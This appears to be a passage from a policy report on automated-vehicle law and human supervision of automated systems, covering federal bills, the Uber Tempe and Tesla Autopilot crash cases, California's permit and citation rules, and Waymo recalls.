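NHTSA would not approve the safety case, and the manufacturer would have to hand it over only when the agency asked. This is also self-certification, but it is much looser than under the brake standard, where the government sets the number. The safety case reports the "acceptance criteria used by the manufacturer". NHTSA could write more exact requirements, and the bill would give it until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring safety cases. If it missed the date, it would have to explain why to two congressional committees.

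Representative Bob Latta's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) went through three versions in about five weeks. It was a discussion draft in early January, and Latta introduced it as a formal bill on 5 February. Representative Gus Bilirakis then offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 February.

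| | January draft | Introduced bill | February substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the system the "driver"? | Yes, in a clause still in brackets | No such clause | No such clause |
| What must the safety case support? | The system meets the needs of vehicle safety | The system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury | The system meets the need for vehicle safety |
| Which state laws would lose force? | Bans on sale or introduction if the maker has a safety case; crash-reporting duties | The same | The same |
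| Which powers does the text expressly leave to states? | None, though injury suits survive | Seven, beginning with traffic laws, plus rules on sale and repair | Nine, including some control over operation |

The changes to the safety test matter less than they seem to, because the 1966 Act already defines vehicle safety in terms of "unreasonable risk". Dropping the driver clause probably also matters less than it seems to, because the clause was a definition for a few sections of federal law and wouldn't have made the software the driver under a state's traffic code.

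The provisions on state law are the more important part. They are narrower than those in the 2017 bill of the same name, which would have displaced state laws on the design, construction or performance of highly automated cars. A state could not ban the sale or introduction of a system "in whole or in part" once the manufacturer had developed a safety case. Nor could it require manufacturers to report crashes to the state, although state agencies would get access to a federal database. The bar on state bans would apply even if NHTSA's 2027 standard was not yet in place and no one at the agency had read the safety case.

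The scope of "in part" is unclear. A rule that driverless cars may not carry passengers at night doesn't stop anyone from selling the cars. But a robotaxi company usually keeps its cars and sells rides, so it might well argue that a limit on its service is a partial ban on introducing the cars. California's permit system would raise the same question.

To address this, the substitute protects state authority over the "operation" of a vehicle that is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the automated driving system. That distinction would work for a human-driven car, but when the system is the operator, nearly everything about how the car operates is also about how the system performs. A state could still rely on the clause for a parking ban or a road closure, but would struggle to use it for rules about how well the car drives.

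The list of state powers limits only the new paragraph on preemption. The 1966 preemption clause is in a separate paragraph and would keep its full force. So if NHTSA turned one of the competencies into a federal standard, a state could not keep a different standard for the same aspect of performance, regardless of the list.

All three texts also preserve common-law liability in almost the same words as the 1966 Act. After *Geier*, those words don't protect every lawsuit. A manufacturer might argue that Congress wanted companies to choose their own methods and acceptance criteria, so a jury could not hold it liable for choosing the wrong ones. A victim would reply, citing *Williamson*, that Congress can leave a choice to companies without shielding that choice from lawsuits. The drafters could have settled this question but did not. The victim seems to have the better argument, since the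 bill contains nothing like the deliberate mix of devices in *Geier*.

In February a House subcommittee sent the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11. Supporters of a federal law mainly argue that a company shouldn't have to satisfy a "patchwork" of state requirements to run the same car in different states. They add that a national market would help American companies compete and would speed the arrival of safer cars and better transport for people who can't drive. The bill's purpose clause lists leadership, safety, mobility, accessibility and jobs.

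Opponents object that states would lose the power to keep a car off their roads, and in return the public would get only a document that the manufacturer writes and the government may never read. They want Congress to require NHTSA to set real standards for driving before limiting what states can do. They also worry that a state that has to get crash reports through a federal database may learn about a local problem late.

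The argument against a patchwork of state rules is strong for equipment, because manufacturers might otherwise have to build different brakes for different states. It is weaker for driving, since human drivers already follow different traffic codes when they cross state lines, and the bill would require software to be able to do so too. It is strongest for permits and paperwork, where a company may have to prove the same thing repeatedly to different agencies. But that is a reason for a common test that states can rely on, and a safety case is a weak test if nobody has to review it.

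In June 2026 the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement on the bill, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Driverless trucks

Trucks fit the division between federal design rules and state driving rules less well, because the federal government has long regulated how people drive them. Federal rules limit drivers' working hours and set standards for commercial licences, although states issue the licences. Within the federal government, NHTSA regulates the vehicle and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration regulates its operation. Different House committees oversee the two agencies.

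That is partly why the trucking rules moved ahead separately. In May 2026 Representatives Sam Graves and Rick Larsen, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House transportation committee, introduced the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill. NACo (2026), the national association of counties, puts the bill at $580 billion over five years. One part of it covers automated trucks and buses that cross state lines.

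Like the SELF DRIVE Act, it relies on a safety case, but it gives the safety case a clearer target. As Peters and colleagues describe it, the Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard under which the manufacturer must show that its truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. That leaves plenty to argue about, including which humans and on which roads, but it is at least a comparison that an outsider could check. The bill would also:

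- require a person on board when an automated vehicle carries certain hazardous materials or mainly children
- require a licensed person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 truck, which may hand back the driving
- keep remote drivers and dispatchers in the United States
- apply existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws to automated trucks

The last provision goes further than it may appear to. States mostly regulate the "operation" of private cars, and the SELF DRIVE Act's drafters had to decide how much of that authority to leave alone, but a federal agency can already override many state safety rules for interstate trucks. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks move from testing to deployment. The bill might override some of the rules that states are now writing.

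The 62–2 vote for the framework that Peters and colleagues report took place in the House transportation committee on 22 May, although their article's title says the House passed it. The full House had not debated or voted on the bill by 6 November and had fewer than 20 working days left to do so (Davis, 2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). The Democrats won the House that month. Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee from January, has said the next round of talks will not start "from scratch" (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). The trucking provisions may therefore return in 2027. Safety advocates quoted by Wilson hope they won't, partly because they think the bill would speed up the arrival of untested vehicles.

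### Is stopping for a school bus design or driving?

School buses are a fair test of these texts, because Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for them. There are at least three rules that a government could write about the problem:

- A traffic rule: any vehicle approaching a school bus with its stop arm out must stop.
- A design rule: before a company sells an automated driving system, the system must be able to detect the bus and stop for it.
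- An entry rule: driverless cars may not operate in the state until they have passed the state's own school-bus test.

These three rules would be separate for a human driver. The traffic rule would bind the driver, the entry rule would be part of the driving test, and nobody would think of the design rule. When software drives, the same code determines whether the car satisfies all three.

| Text | Traffic rule | Design rule | State entry rule |
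| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1966 Act, with today's standards | The state's | No federal standard on the point | The state may have one |
| SELF DRIVE Act, January draft | The state's, though no clause protects it | The safety case must explain how the system copes | In doubt if it amounts to a partial ban |
| SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced | The state's, and the bill protects it | The same | The same |
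| SELF DRIVE Act, substitute | The state's, and the bill protects it | The same | In doubt, and the "operation" clause is little help |
| BUILD America 250 Act, for interstate trucks | The state's, which federal truck rules already require drivers to obey | The safety case, and perhaps later standards | At risk from federal truck preemption |
| NHTSA's planned standard, if it covers school buses | Probably still the state's | A federal test | Not unless identical to the federal test |

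All versions of the SELF DRIVE Act require that a system "can" comply with traffic law, which is reassuring but doesn't settle how to treat individual violations. A car that drives past a bus might break state law even though its manufacturer had an adequate safety case. Someone would then have to decide whether this was a single error, for which a fine might be enough, or evidence of a defect in every car with the same software.

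States also differ on details, such as whether oncoming traffic must stop for a bus on a divided road. NHTSA could test whether the software is able to stop for a bus in a standard scene, while each state continued to decide which traffic must stop. That would be a sensible division, and it resembles the old one.

The line between vehicle design and driving is harder to draw when a state writes a rule for software alone. Suppose a legislature requires driverless cars, but not human drivers, to wait five seconds after a school bus's stop arm folds away. The state could call this a traffic law, and it might have good reason to pass it if the software tended to miss children who were late to cross. A manufacturer would call it a performance standard, because the only way to comply is to change the program. Under the 1966 clause, the rule would probably stand until NHTSA issued a standard for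 the same behaviour. A court would then have to decide whether waiting and stopping are the same "aspect of performance".

The entry rule is the most at risk and the closest equivalent to a driving test. If Congress removed it, a car might encounter a school bus before anyone outside the company had checked that it stops for them. A federal test could provide that check, but NHTSA hasn't written one yet.

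The BUILD America 250 Act would add to these rules by requiring a person on board an automated school bus.

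## Making a person responsible for watching the system

Keeping a person on board is the most common way to preserve the old division between vehicle law and driving law once software does part of the driving. If someone in the car has a duty to watch the road, the police can still fine a driver, the state can still suspend a licence and victims can still sue someone for carelessness. All Level 2 driver assistance works this way. But it relies on people to keep watching the road while software does part of the driving, which they turn out to be bad at.

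### What the person has to notice

A Level 2 system follows the lane markings and the vehicle ahead, adjusting the steering and speed many times a second. If it misses a hazard, it usually gives no warning, because it has found nothing to warn about. To prevent a crash, the person has to:

- see the hazard
- realise that the car isn't going to deal with it
- choose between braking and steering
- take control in time

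Someone driving an ordinary car can skip the second step. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary truck at 100 km/h, and its automated system normally starts to brake 100 metres away but this time doesn't. The person watching takes one second to be sure the system isn't braking and another to get a foot on the pedal, and by then the car has covered 56 metres. It has 44 metres left, and the federal brake standard allows a car up to 70 metres to stop from that speed.

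Drivers can be much slower to take back control. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published an experiment in which 26 people sat in a simulated automated car at 70 mph and took over when alerted. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for those who had only been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The drivers had no need to hurry because nothing dangerous was happening, but they also got an alert, which a Level 2 driver may not get.

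Watching the road isn't always enough, either. In 2018 Trent Victor, a safety researcher at Volvo, and colleagues described test-track experiments with 76 people in cars that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour. Each car then approached a garbage bag or a stationary car that it would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits didn't prevent this. A camera that checks where drivers are looking would not have flagged these drivers, who apparently expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

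The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates crashes but doesn't regulate cars. Its report on the Tempe crash described below, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites evidence of "automation complacency" in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. Supervision tends to get worse as a system improves, because people monitor a machine less well when it rarely fails.

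In a hypothetical example, a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 95% of them, which leaves 5 crashes per 100,000 miles. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable but the driver then catches only 60% of its mistakes, there are still 4 crashes. The driver has the same legal duty in both cases but is much less able to perform it with the more reliable system.

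### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed her at 39 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The car's records and cameras let investigators reconstruct the last few seconds.

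| Seconds before impact | The system | The safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds off braking for one second | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
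| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing there. Uber had also added the one-second delay deliberately, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Vasquez was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the system didn't alert her during that second.

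Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and the NTSB concluded that this was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers told the court that the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone.

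Uber had reason to expect something like this. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, although she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

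The NTSB, which does not decide legal liability, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to address their complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk; and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In a one-page letter in March 2019, the county attorney who reviewed the case found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

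According to Meyer (2019), Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. The state's governor had already suspended its testing there. When Uber resumed tests in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Although Vasquez could have put her phone away, only Uber could have taken these precautions before the crash.

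### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The supervisor in the Tempe crash was an employee, but the one in *Benavides v. Tesla* was a customer, which made it easier for Tesla to present the crash as someone else's mistake.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

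McGee settled with the victims separately. At the trial against Tesla, they argued that the car's design was defective because it lacked three things:

- a block on using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

Tesla argued that McGee caused the crash. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but allowed the main claims to go to a jury. Stempel (2025) reported that McGee's admission that he drove unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

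In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's 33% share was $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

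Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and in August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. If the court won't do either, the states want it to remove the punitive damages or limit them to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. In an earlier motion to the trial court, Tesla argued that the Constitution limits punitive damages to its share of the compensation, which would make the total about $85 million.

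*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the best case for Tesla. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and the brief argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Drivers already knew they had to pay attention. Braking for objects outside the lane could also make a car stop for hazards that weren't there and risk being hit from behind.

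Those are good objections to the claim about braking, but they do little to answer the claim about where Autopilot could be used. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, which summarizes the ruling that sent the case to trial, describes this claim as a theory that drivers could turn on Autopilot on roads it was not designed to handle, including the one where McGee crashed. A driver can misuse a system on such a road only if the company lets the system run there.

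Splitting the fault can also mean that liability gives Tesla too little reason to prevent crashes like McGee's, if the company expects to pay only a third of the losses. The jury may not have intended this. Liability has the same weakness when victims can't afford to pursue small claims. In this case, punitive damages more than covered the other two-thirds, but most injury verdicts don't include them.

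### The moral crumple zone

In both cases the person in the seat took most of the blame, and in Tempe that person was the only one to face criminal charges. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system, despite having had little control over it.

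One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and they had to take over at a very bad moment. They mishandled the aircraft, which made it easy to blame them for the crash and overlook the role of automation.

A 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues suggests that people tend to assign blame this way. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, but when both did, they blamed the machine less.

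The usual argument for holding drivers responsible is that they knew the job and accepted it. The prosecutor in Tempe told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Drivers may also be less careful if the law excuses them. Even with a good system running, the driver can take some precautions that nobody else can, such as leaving a dropped phone on the floor.

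Elish's argument is weaker for Vasquez and McGee than for the pilots, because both drivers looked away for reasons that had nothing to do with driving. The reply works better for some parts of the duty than others. The threat of a penalty may persuade drivers to put their phones out of reach before setting off, which anyone can do. It won't much help them stay fully alert for hours while watching a machine that almost never fails, because few people can do that. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly in that situation.

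It seems fair, then, to punish a driver for deciding to watch a television show at the wheel. But that does not by itself justify reducing the company's responsibility, especially when it has designed a job in which people will predictably stop paying attention.

### Approving an AI system's work

The online shop's refund system raises the same problem. Suppose the agent prepares each refund and an employee clicks "approve" before any money leaves. Unlike Vasquez, the employee can take as long as they like over a single claim, but clearing 400 claims in a seven-hour day leaves an average of 63 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, 400 checks would take about 33 hours, so a shop that gives the job to one person has in effect decided that most claims won't be properly checked.

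Recent evidence on how well people catch AI errors is not encouraging. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a version of ChatGPT. All the doctors had already been trained to use AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate mistakes into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for those who received unaltered advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but the participants were trained professionals who had reason to expect some bad advice.

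An earlier study shows more directly how often people fail to catch a wrong suggestion. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

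There is less evidence about people supervising AI agents. In a 2025 paper, Gaole He and colleagues studied 248 people using agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The users could review the agent's plan before it acted, but they easily misjudged plans that looked plausible. This is a serious weakness in an approval step, since fluent AI models can make a bad plan look sensible.

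Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Other figures from the company suggest that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which is closer to what a Level 2 driver does. The figures don't show how many problems they missed.

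### When supervision should count in law

A supervisor should be legally responsible for a machine's mistake only if they had a realistic chance of catching it. That requires enough time, information, skill and power to stop the machine.

The person needs enough **time** to notice and understand a problem as well as act on it. Vasquez had enough time if she was watching from the start, but an alert 0.2 seconds before impact came too late to help. Whether the refund employee has enough time depends more on the number of claims than on how fast the employee reacts.

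**Information** has to come from a source other than the system's own account of what it did. If the agent invents a delivery record and then summarises the claim, an employee who reads only the summary has nothing to check it against. The employee needs to see the original order and know which kinds of claims the agent tends to get wrong.

Using AI can erode **skill**. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of these procedures before the clinics introduced AI for some colonoscopies and in 22% afterwards, though other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall. In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a related problem among 52 mostly junior programmers. Those who learned a new programming tool with AI help scored 50% on a test afterwards,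 compared with 67% for those who learned it without AI, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors.

**Power to stop** means being able to halt the action before it causes harm, without being punished for it. A "stop" button doesn't help much if the agent has already sent the money, or if the employee's manager disciplines anyone who approves fewer than 400 claims a day.

The company that sets up the job controls most of these conditions, so it should have to show that they existed before it blames the supervisor. It could do this by planting known errors in the work, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If the shop plants 50 false claims over a month and the employee catches 15, it knows the employee is missing 70% of them. It can then give the employee more time, have the agent handle fewer claims or accept that it will pay for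 the mistakes.

Legislators have started to address the problem in two ways. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and UK law gives the person in the seat of an authorised self-driving car immunity for how the car drives itself. Neither approach would excuse someone who ignored a clear request to take over. An employee who tells an AI agent to "clear today's refund requests" and goes to lunch is in a different position, because nobody is supervising the agent while they are away, though they may have been careless in giving it the task.

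## Permits, traffic tickets and recalls when software drives

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that the officers couldn't write a ticket because there was no human driver.

Driving tests, retraining and licence suspensions have the same problem. States have had to rebuild all these tools for software, and California did so in the most detail, in 2026.

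### Who is the operator in state law?

A ticket needs someone to pay it. State laws disagree about who that is when software is driving.

| State | Legal operator while the system is driving |
| --- | --- |
| Florida (2019 law) | The automated driving system |
| Texas (2017 law) | The owner of the automated driving system, for traffic law only |
| California (2012 law) | The person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever switched the system on |

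Florida's answer describes who is driving most accurately, but it doesn't help much with enforcement because software can't pay a fine. Texas names a party who can, which works well when a robotaxi company owns both the cars and the software. It is less clear who that party is for a private car, whose buyer may own the vehicle but only license the software. Texas also treats the system as holding a driving licence, so nobody has to pass a test.

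California's answer made sense in 2012, when companies tested their cars with an employee at the wheel, but it is hard to apply to a taxi with an empty front seat. The passenger isn't the operator, because the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a passenger as someone who may choose a destination but doesn't engage the technology. The car also has no "driver" under these rules, which use that word only for a person controlling the car when it is not in autonomous mode.

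Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice instead of ticketing a driver, but the state relies mainly on the manufacturer's permit.

### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses human drivers and also issues permits to companies with automated cars. The permits cover three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which lets a company charge the public for rides. The DMV adopted new rules for all three on 28 April 2026.

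California now requires a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 before deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, up to 400,000 of which can be driven in other states.

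These distances are too short to show that a car is safe. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, with roughly one police-reported crash for every half a million miles, so an ordinary human driver would probably drive 50,000 miles without one. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At that average of about 61,000 miles a day, its fleet could meet the 50,000-mile requirement in less than a day. Test miles can screen out systems that are plainly not ready, but they can do little more.

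The company must also describe its safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to include evidence about what happens when parts fail, hazards that arise when everything works as designed, AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV can ask outside experts to review the safety case, and it approves the permit only if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The SELF DRIVE Act, now before Congress, would not require such a review.

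**Limits on the permit.** A deployment permit covers only the conditions that the company applied for, much as an ordinary licence doesn't let its holder drive a heavy truck. The company needs a new approval to:

- drive on a new type of road or in a new area
- raise its top speed by more than 15 mph
- change its hours of operation
- remove a restriction, such as one on driving in fog

The permit also requires the company to have an update ready by the date a change in traffic law takes effect, a duty that human drivers don't have in practice. If the car belongs to someone else, the manufacturer must not let it drive itself until the available updates are installed.

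**Remote staff.** Some of the old rules for drivers now apply to people who work remotely. The DMV distinguishes a remote driver, who steers and brakes from a distance, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice when it encounters something it can't handle. Both need a driving licence and training. The California Assembly notes that a foreign licence counts, so staff can do the work from abroad. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of smaller vehicles have no such limit, although a taxi driver in the state must take a six-hour break after 12 hours.

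**Emergency zones.** On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it. One message can redirect a whole fleet, while turning back human drivers would take a police officer at the roadblock. If cars enter the area anyway, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

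### What happens when police send a notice

California's 2024 law on driverless traffic violations, AB 1777, began as a plan to hold manufacturers liable in traffic court. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, objected in letters about the bill that traffic courts collect unpaid fines by suspending licences and taking money from wages, and a manufacturer has neither a driving licence nor wages (Jasperson (2024), in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024*). The Council dropped its opposition once legislators removed the courts from the bill.

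An officer who sees a violation can still issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which records the alleged offence, the time, the place and the number plate. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

The only certain consequence of a notice is that the manufacturer has to report it. A notice carries no fine or penalty points. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, it doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute it. After receiving the report, the DMV may ask for video and sensor data, and it can suspend a company that doesn't answer. It can also restrict or suspend the permit if it decides the cars pose an unreasonable risk. But no set number of notices triggers any of these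 steps, and the Assembly's paper calls it "unclear what, if any, actions" the DMV may take.

The missing fine may not matter much. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Rodriguez that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that the important thing is what happens with the information. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars breaks a traffic rule 2,000 times a year, and police catch one violation in 20. At $300 each, the fines come to $30,000, less than the cost of one engineer. If each car earns $200 a day and the state takes the fleet off the road for a week, the company loses $1.4 million.

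The missing licence points are harder to replace. California can suspend a person's licence for four points in a year. A fleet that drove 22 million miles a year and committed one violation every 300,000 miles would collect about 75 notices a year, while a person driving 12,000 miles a year at the same rate would get one ticket every 25 years. A fair system would have to count violations per mile, and perhaps give more weight to repeats of the same violation, which suggest the software still has the same fault.

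### Waymo and the school buses

Texas had nearly the opposite arrangement, with fines for violations but, until recently, no state permit to restrict.

In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The fullest record comes from Austin, where school buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass them illegally. In November, the school district told Waymo that the cameras had recorded its cars passing illegally 19 times since the school year began. At least five of those incidents happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software.

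The district could issue citations, as it did to human drivers, but it couldn't order the cars off the road. It asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. Texas barred local governments from regulating automated cars and did not yet have its own permit system, which it created in a 2025 law.

The federal process went further, and in December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, one of six recalls of its fleet by June 2026, according to Parks in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Waymo had already installed the new software in every car before it filed, whereas a recall for faulty brakes can take years to reach all the owners.

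Waymo cars kept passing stopped buses in Austin, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. Its preliminary findings on an incident that month pointed to a human mistake. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Better training for remote assistants or a second check might prevent that mistake, but new driving software wouldn't necessarily do so.

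A school district police official compared Waymo unfavourably with human drivers, about 98% of whom don't receive a second citation after their first. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because one driver meets few school buses in a year, while Waymo's software meets them all over the city every school day. But the official had identified a real problem, because Waymo had changed the software and told the district and the federal government about it without reliably changing the behaviour.

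### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo began offering rides on highways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Parks, the cars in Phoenix didn't recognise signs closing the ramps. In the Bay Area, some cars didn't recognise the construction zone, while in other cases the software put more weight on avoiding a different hazard.

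One passenger posted that his Waymo had driven through cones and sped away from the police, leaving him feeling "utterly helpless" (SFist, 2026). Waymo suspended its freeway service in May. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, which would stay off freeways until they had new software (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

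On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective action. Under the DMV's rules, an imminent hazard means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the state waits until its investigation is finished, so the restriction took effect immediately. A company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but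 asking doesn't suspend the order.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, although the DMV has no authority there. Waymo kept operating on city streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To get the restriction lifted, it has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has given no date for a decision. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two further safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

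Waymo has a reasonable case that these incidents were rare. It said in May that its cars safely handled construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have had about 610,000 such encounters in April and May, and the 13 reported failures would be about one in 47,000. Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident, and Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over all its driverless miles.

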